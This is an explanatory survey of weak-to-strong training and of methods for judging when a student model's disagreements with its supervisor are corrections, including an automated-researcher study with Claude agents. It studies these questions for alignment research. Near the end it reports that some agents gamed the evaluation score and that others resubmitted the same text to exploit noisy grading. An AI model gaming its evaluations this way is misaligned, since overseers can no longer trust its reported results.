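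### Labels that make sense together

Wen and colleagues developed internal coherence maximization (ICM), which relies less on logic and more on what a pretrained model already associates. It looks for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The score is:

score = α · Σ log P(label | question, all other labels) − number of contradictions

The sum is high when the labels appear to follow a single concept the model has learned, such as mathematical correctness. The second term penalises pairs of labels that cannot both be true, such as "correct" for two different answers to the same problem. It also prevents the trivial solution of giving every example the same label. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms.

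Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method builds one gradually:

1. Give a few examples, usually eight, random labels.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model finds most likely, given the labels so far.
3. If this creates a contradiction, switch to the consistent combination with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises the overall score. Otherwise keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.
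5. Repeat, sometimes returning to examples that already have labels.

Wen and colleagues then finetuned the model on the resulting labels. The table compares its test accuracy (%) with that of CCS and of the same model finetuned on true or human labels.

| Task | ICM | True labels | Human labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematical solutions | 77.0 | 78.1 | – | 67.0 |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 90.9 | 92.0 | – | 63.0 |
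| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0 | – | 65.5 | 53.0 |

On the blog posts, ICM reached about 80% accuracy, compared with 60% for the human annotators. Wen and colleagues also applied ICM to a much larger model, using it to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. This assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. These scores came from another model's ratings, so they don't measure correctness directly.

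ICM assumes that the most coherent labelling, as judged by the model, is the one the developer wants. Wen and colleagues built a task where this is false. They counted whichever of two poems mentioned the sun as the better one, but the model had no information about this preference, and ICM did no better than guessing.

Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with true labels, some of which they had flipped at random to match ICM's accuracy. Models did better with ICM's labels, and the researchers suspect this is because those labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, many of the remaining errors probably fit that understanding too, and a search for coherence would give no reason to flag them.

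When the student and supervisor disagree, ICM can show which answer the strong model would favour without any weak labels. If the trained student gives the same answer, it probably didn't learn it from the supervisor's mistakes. But the answer could still be a mistake from pretraining, which would affect both the student's answer and the ICM label.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to use coherence. It treats ICM, self-training and debate between copies of a model as ways of finding behaviour that is jointly likely under the pretrained model. It argues that the pretrained model's probabilities are the best available starting assumption when labels are scarce, because the model is the closest practical approximation to the process that generated its data. However, that data is human text, which contains widely shared mistakes.

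### Stress tests from 2026

Canavan and colleagues tested CCS, several related probes and a substitute for ICM that uses less compute, but not ICM itself. The substitute repeatedly relabels examples using the model's previous answers. In the tests on mathematical solutions described earlier, adding a character who agreed with one solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

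They also tested what happens when one answer is much more common than the other. The task was to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones, and either 99% or 100% of the unlabelled training examples were safe. No unsupervised method had an AUC above 0.75. A probe trained on true labels for a much easier task, comparing the sizes of numbers, reached 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

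A third test mixed mathematical solutions with political value judgements, which have no factual answer. A reliable method should have high confidence on the mathematics and low confidence on the politics, but every method had about the same confidence on both. Combining several probes, or combining unsupervised training with labels for an easy task, helped in only some tests.

Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, for example if a developer relied on these methods to detect wrongdoing that people cannot recognise.

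### Predicting the weak labels from the student's activations

The developer can also check whether each weak label fits the pattern of the others in the student's internal representation. They train a simple classifier on the student's frozen activations to predict the weak labels, then apply it to examples it wasn't trained on. If an example's weak label differs from the prediction, the label may be wrong.

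This test assumes that the truth follows a simple pattern in the student's representation and the supervisor's errors do not. Random errors often fit this assumption, but the experiments with constructed errors showed that errors affecting all similar examples do not. The expansion measure described earlier comes closer to showing whether correct labels can outweigh wrong ones, but computing it requires true labels.

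Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, look for the examples that teach the student most. They suppose that an example can contain an easy pattern, which both models can use, a hard pattern, which only the student can use, or both. They call examples with both patterns overlaps, and the share of overlaps in a dataset its overlap density. The supervisor labels overlaps correctly using the easy pattern, and the student can learn the hard pattern from those labels. The student can then answer questions that contain only the hard pattern, where the supervisor is often wrong.

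Shin and colleagues detect overlaps without true labels in two steps:

1. Separate the examples on which the supervisor has low confidence, and treat them as having only the hard pattern.
2. Compare each remaining example with this group, using the inner product of their representations. A large absolute value suggests that the example also contains the hard pattern.

In a simple case, each example has two numbers, one for the easy pattern and one for the hard pattern. An example with only the hard pattern is (0, 1). Its inner product is 0 with an easy-only example, (1, 0), but 1 with an overlap example, (1, 1), which has both patterns. Real representations don't separate the patterns this cleanly. Shin and colleagues prove that the method becomes less reliable as the noise and the number of dimensions increase.

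They tested it on 19 language datasets with the same supervisor and student as EleutherAI. Students generally became more accurate as the proportion of detected overlaps in their training data rose. With few overlaps or unreliable detection, students could end up worse than their supervisors. Shin and colleagues also used the detector to choose between two sources of data, one with many detected overlaps and one with few. This gave better students than sampling from both sources at random on some datasets but not others.

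Overlap density is therefore a way to choose training data rather than to settle individual disputes. The theory suggests that a student's contradictions are most likely to be corrections when an example has only the hard pattern. But the method finds those examples through the supervisor's low confidence. If the supervisor were confidently wrong about a whole class of questions, the method would group them with the questions the supervisor had labelled reliably.

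### Confidence and repeated training runs

A student's confidence does little to distinguish corrections from mistakes, because checking its calibration normally requires true labels and the auxiliary confidence loss raises confidence in both right and wrong answers.

A possible alternative is to check whether a model keeps its answer under pressure. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) tests this by showing a model several other agents that all give the same wrong answer, or a misleading source that appears authoritative. But a model can hold a common misconception as firmly as a correct answer.

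A developer can also train several copies of the student, each with a different random seed and order of examples, and trust only the contradictions that appear in every copy. This removes contradictions caused by chance, but not mistakes that come from something all the copies share, such as the pretrained model or the weak labels.

Suppose a student contradicts its supervisor on 100 questions. Of these, 40 are corrections, 30 are accidental mistakes, and 30 are mistakes with a shared cause. Each additional copy of the student has a 50% chance of repeating each accidental mistake and a 95% chance of repeating each of the other contradictions.

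| Contradictions that remain | One student | All of five students |
|---|---|---|
| Corrections | 40 | 32.6 |
| Accidental mistakes | 30 | 1.9 |
| Shared mistakes | 30 | 24.4 |
| q | 40% | 55% |

Requiring agreement among five copies removes nearly all accidental mistakes and raises q from 40% to 55%. Adding more copies could not raise it above 57%, because shared mistakes are as stable across copies as corrections are.

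The experiments by Farquhar and colleagues are an example of this with probes instead of whole models. With the random words, different runs of CCS found different features, so a developer would have seen that something was wrong. With Alice's stated opinion, the runs mostly found the same feature, which was Alice's opinion.

### Spot checks

If someone can judge at least some of the disputes, the simplest approach is to check a random sample of them. The share in which the student turns out to be right is a direct estimate of q. With 95% confidence, the number of checks needed for a margin of error m is at most about:

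n = 0.25 · (1.96 / m)²

| Margin of error | Disputes to check |
|---|---|
| ±10 percentage points | About 100 |
| ±5 percentage points | About 400 |
| ±3 percentage points | About 1,100 |

Suppose the student and supervisor disagree on 20% of questions, and the student is right in 65 of 100 checked disputes. The estimate of q is 65%, give or take 9 points. Since D is already known, the formula D(2q − 1) gives an improvement of 6 percentage points, with a range of about 2 to 10. This would be good evidence that the student had improved.

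Sampling only from the disputes saves a lot of work, because a sample of 100 questions from the whole dataset would contain only about 20 disputes, and the margin of error for q would be about 21 points. The result is still an average, so a developer needs a separate sample for each subject to find out whether the student is, for example, usually right about science but usually wrong about law.

These calculations assume that the adjudicators, the people who settle the disputes, are always right. If they make random errors and are right with probability p, the share of disputes they award to the student is:

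observed share = q · p + (1 − q) · (1 − p)

If q is 75% and the adjudicators are right 60% of the time, like the people who judged the blog posts, the observed share is only 55%. A developer who knows p, the adjudicators' accuracy, can correct for this, but needs about 25 times as many checks for the same precision. A margin of ±10 points takes about 2,400 checks.

Errors that the adjudicators share with the supervisor are much more damaging. Suppose q is again 75%, but the adjudicators repeat the supervisor's mistake in 60% of the cases where the student corrects it, and judge all the remaining disputes correctly. The student then appears to be right in only 30% of disputes, and a developer would conclude that it had become worse when it had improved. Checking more disputes would only make the 30% estimate more precise. Having several adjudicators judge each dispute wouldn't help either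 if they all made the same mistakes.

Adjudicators could also make the opposite error and side with a student that argues convincingly for its mistakes. They are most useful when they have something the supervisor lacked, such as more time, specialist knowledge, a way to run the disputed program, or the eventual outcome of a prediction.

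## Automated search for methods and a trial on a production model

Techniques for judging disputes without true labels can be combined in many ways, and it is hard to predict which combinations will help. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, published in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic asked nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, to invent, test and improve weak-to-strong methods. The students trained without true labels, but the agents chose between methods using a score that the researchers computed from true labels.

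### The search

The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with four billion. The task was to pick the better of two chatbot replies, the kind of task on which students gained least in the 2023 experiments. The test set combined new examples from the training sources with examples from two other benchmarks.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Each agent then got its own computing environment, along with access to a shared forum, a shared code store, and a server that returned the PGR of any predictions it submitted. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 after five days and 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000.

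The comparison wasn't quite equal. The researchers were tuning methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code to start from. The researchers also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. In a second run without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, and according to Anthropic their PGR was almost triple the researchers', compared with more than four times as high in the first run.

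Because the agents' best students beat their supervisor, q was above one half, but the study doesn't report the agreement rates needed to say how far above. It also doesn't describe the method that reached 0.97, but it does describe five others:

| Method | What happens to a doubtful weak label | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency probe | Training almost ignores it if a probe of the student disagrees | 0.93 |
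| EM posterior | A probability based on both models replaces it | 0.78 |
| Overlap density | Training leaves it out if it fits poorly with the student's representation of similar examples | 0.75 |
| MDL curriculum | Training postpones it if the supervisor was unsure | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | A prediction from a student trained on other examples replaces it, softened towards 50% if the student learned little from the example | 0.62 |

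### Estimating when the supervisor is wrong

The EM posterior method estimates how reliable the supervisor is on each kind of example. EM stands for expectation–maximisation, the alternating procedure that Dawid and Skene used for patients' records. Call the two replies A and B. The method has six steps:

1. Ask the untrained student which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the replies. Record how strongly it leans towards A or B each time.
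2. Describe each example by the supervisor's confidence, the student's average leaning, how much that leaning varies between wordings, and whether the two models favour the same reply.
3. Use these features to estimate how often the supervisor picks A when A is better, and how often it picks A when B is better. With no true labels available, choose the estimates that make the observed weak labels most probable.
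4. Combine these rates with the student's leaning by Bayes' rule, which gives a probability that A is better.
5. Adjust how sharp these probabilities are, and finetune the student on them.
6. Use the trained student's predictions to re-estimate the supervisor's error rates and recalculate the probabilities. Go through the training and re-estimation twice.

Suppose the supervisor picks A, but the student gives A a probability of only 30%. The result depends on the estimated error rates:

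| Supervisor picks A when A is better | Supervisor picks A when B is better | Resulting probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 66% |
| 70% | 40% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 30% |

In the first row, the supervisor is reliable enough that its answer outweighs the student's. In the second, the student's answer narrowly outweighs the supervisor's. In the last, the supervisor's answer carries no information, so the target is the student's own prediction. The auxiliary confidence loss, by contrast, gives the student's answer the same weight on every example.

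The accuracy of the error rates in step 3 depends on the assumptions behind them. The method in effect uses the student's leaning in place of the missing true labels, so if the student is confidently wrong about a whole class of questions, the method will treat the supervisor's correct labels there as errors. One of the features in step 2 also depends on the weak label that step 3 is meant to explain, so the result is better treated as a useful score than as a strict probability.

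### Setting disputed examples aside

The consistency-probe method, which the study calls "CCS + Evolution Strategy Refinement", doesn't try to decide who is right. It uses contrast-consistent search (CCS), the label-free search for consistent answers in a model's activations, to get a second opinion on each weak label:

1. Show the student each pair of replies in both orders and train a CCS probe on each layer of its activations. Keep the layer where the probe's loss is lowest.
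2. Take the side of the probe that agrees with most of the weak labels as the one that means "better".
3. Give each training example a weight. If the probe and the supervisor agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, it is the lower one multiplied by a small number.
4. Draw a new training set in which examples with higher weights appear more often, and finetune the student on its weak labels for one pass.
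5. Improve the student by trial and error. Make a small random change to some of its parameters, try the opposite change too, and move towards whichever does better on 200 unlabelled training examples. A student does well here if it is confident and picks the same reply in either order.
6. Repeat all this with 16 random seeds. Combine the resulting students' answers, leaving out the most extreme ones.

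If the probe is 90% confident, the supervisor is 70% confident and the small number is 0.05, an example has a weight of 0.9 when they agree and 0.035 when they disagree. It therefore appears about 26 times as often when they agree.

Dropping a disputed example does little harm if enough undisputed examples remain. The student learns the task from those and then gives its own answers to the disputed questions. It can therefore contradict its supervisor even though the training neither rewards it for disagreeing nor pushes it much to agree.

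But if the probe and the supervisor make the same mistake, the wrong label gets a high weight. Step 5 may not remove such mistakes, because a student can be consistently wrong. The study also doesn't show how much of the 0.93 came from setting disputes aside. Combining 16 students probably helped too, and asking each student about both orders of the replies may also have helped.

### Transfer to mathematics and code

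Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' best methods from the chat task and applied them to two other tasks, judging whether math solutions were correct and judging whether computer programs were correct. They allowed themselves to retune each method's settings but not to add or remove components.

The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code score was still about double the best human-tuned result. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. Wen and colleagues explain that it relies heavily on the student's unaided predictions, which were much poorer on code than on mathematics. The confidence loss had a similar limitation in the 2023 experiments.

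The study doesn't specify which methods these were, except that the first was the overall winner, so it is unclear whether the EM posterior or consistency-probe method works outside the chat data.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

Wen and colleagues also tried the EM posterior method on Claude Sonnet 4, one of Anthropic's commercial models. They used the company's production training system and a dataset of comparisons between more and less helpful chat replies. The best version of the method improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

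They attribute this to the student. When they asked the base model to choose between two replies, its preferences were too weak to correct many labels. In the earlier example (second row of the table), a student that gave A a probability of 30% narrowly overturned the supervisor's label. If it had given A 48%, the same calculation would have produced 62% for A, and the label would have stood. A student with almost no preference either way rarely overturns a label, so the method is then close to naive finetuning.

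Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the model's knowledge. They had it answer with a single letter, and did not try letting it reason first or comparing the probabilities it gave to longer continuations. This is plausible, but they haven't tested it. They also suggest that the agents' methods may tend to exploit features of the models and data on which the agents developed them.

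The trial provides little evidence about the other methods. Anthropic's summary calls the tested method the agents' "most effective", but the study identifies it as EM posterior, whose PGR of 0.78 was well below the best. Neither the winning method nor the consistency probe has a published production result. The study gives no supervisor or ceiling accuracy for Sonnet 4, so readers can't convert the 0.5 points into a PGR or tell how much room there was for improvement.

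A developer could notice weak preferences without true labels, because the model's probabilities would all be close to 50%. The failure on code is harder to spot, because the model can assign the same high probabilities to wrong answers as to right ones.

### Choosing methods by a true-label score

The agents couldn't see the true labels, but every PGR score contained some information about them. An agent could submit predictions, see the score, change its method and resubmit any number of times. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set was therefore essentially a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. With unlimited scoring, some agents also gamed the evaluation instead of solving the problem, and the researchers disqualified any such entries they detected.

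Even honest selection makes the winning score higher than the method's real performance. Suppose 100 methods all have a real PGR of 0.5, and random variation moves each measured score by about 0.05 in either direction. The highest of the 100 scores would be about 0.63 on average. This effect is far too small to explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it makes the last few hundredths of the agents' score hard to interpret.

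Repeated use of a test set often does less harm than expected. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) draws on theory showing that methods chosen through repeated testing still work on new data if only limited information passes from the test set into the method. A 20-line procedure has little room to store the answers to thousands of questions. Late in the agents' search, PGR kept rising while the complexity of their methods stayed about the same, which is also some evidence against overfitting. But in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), where agents wrote software to analyse recordings of Quran recitation, a gap in raw scores that seemed decisive disappeared on held-out data.

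The theory covers new examples of the same kind. It doesn't guarantee that a method will work on a different task or a different pair of models, and the disappointing results in this study came from those changes.

### Follow-up studies

No independent replication of the April result appears to have been published by early December 2026, although the code and data are public. The closest follow-up has two of the same researchers among its authors. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. This was not weak-to-strong training, but the evaluation dealt with some of the earlier study's problems:

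- The agents optimised their scores on three to five benchmarks for each behaviour instead of one.
- A further benchmark stayed hidden from them.
- The final test was a series of simulated conversations that played no part in choosing the methods.

The agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, their methods didn't generalise. This is a reason to be cautious about the April search, which used only the chat data. Chen and colleagues also point out that their best results are biased upwards, because each is the highest of about 150 noisy scores.

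Automated search was more successful with a production-grade model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full alignment training. But audits of this kind had guided the search, and the training didn't use weak labels. The experiment shows that automated search can help with a large model when there is a score to optimize, but it doesn't show that a student's disagreements with its supervisor can be trusted.

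*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies weak-to-strong training on chat preferences more directly, though it does not examine the agents' methods. It finds that improvements on one preference dataset can fail to carry over to another. The supervisors also have this problem. One trained on HelpSteer3, which the agents also used, judged 75.7% of comparisons from that dataset correctly, but only 59.4% of those from another collection of helpfulness judgements.

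### Searching where there is no score

If nobody can check the answers, PGR can't be computed and so can't guide a search. A developer can still run every step of the EM posterior or consistency-probe method, but can't tell which of hundreds of candidate methods produced the best student.

One option is to search for methods on tasks with known answers, then apply the best one to a task without them. The transfer tests were a small trial of this approach, with two methods and two new tasks. PGR was 0.94, 0.75 and 0.47 in three cases and worse than no improvement in the fourth. Wen and colleagues could measure these results because they had true labels for the new tasks, and they may also have needed those labels to retune the methods. Without the labels, a developer could not have identified which of the four students the training had harmed.

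Another option is to replace the true-label score with a model's judgement. Arcadia Impact, which runs similar experiments, describes one attempt in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026). Its agents had to improve a blog post that language models graded. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed, because the agents had found that the grades were noisy and kept resubmitting the same text to get a higher grade by chance.

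People could judge the methods instead, but they also have blind spots. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that optimising research for human approval leaves mainly the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. In weak-to-strong training, reviewers who share the supervisor's misconceptions would give the highest ratings to methods that preserve those misconceptions.
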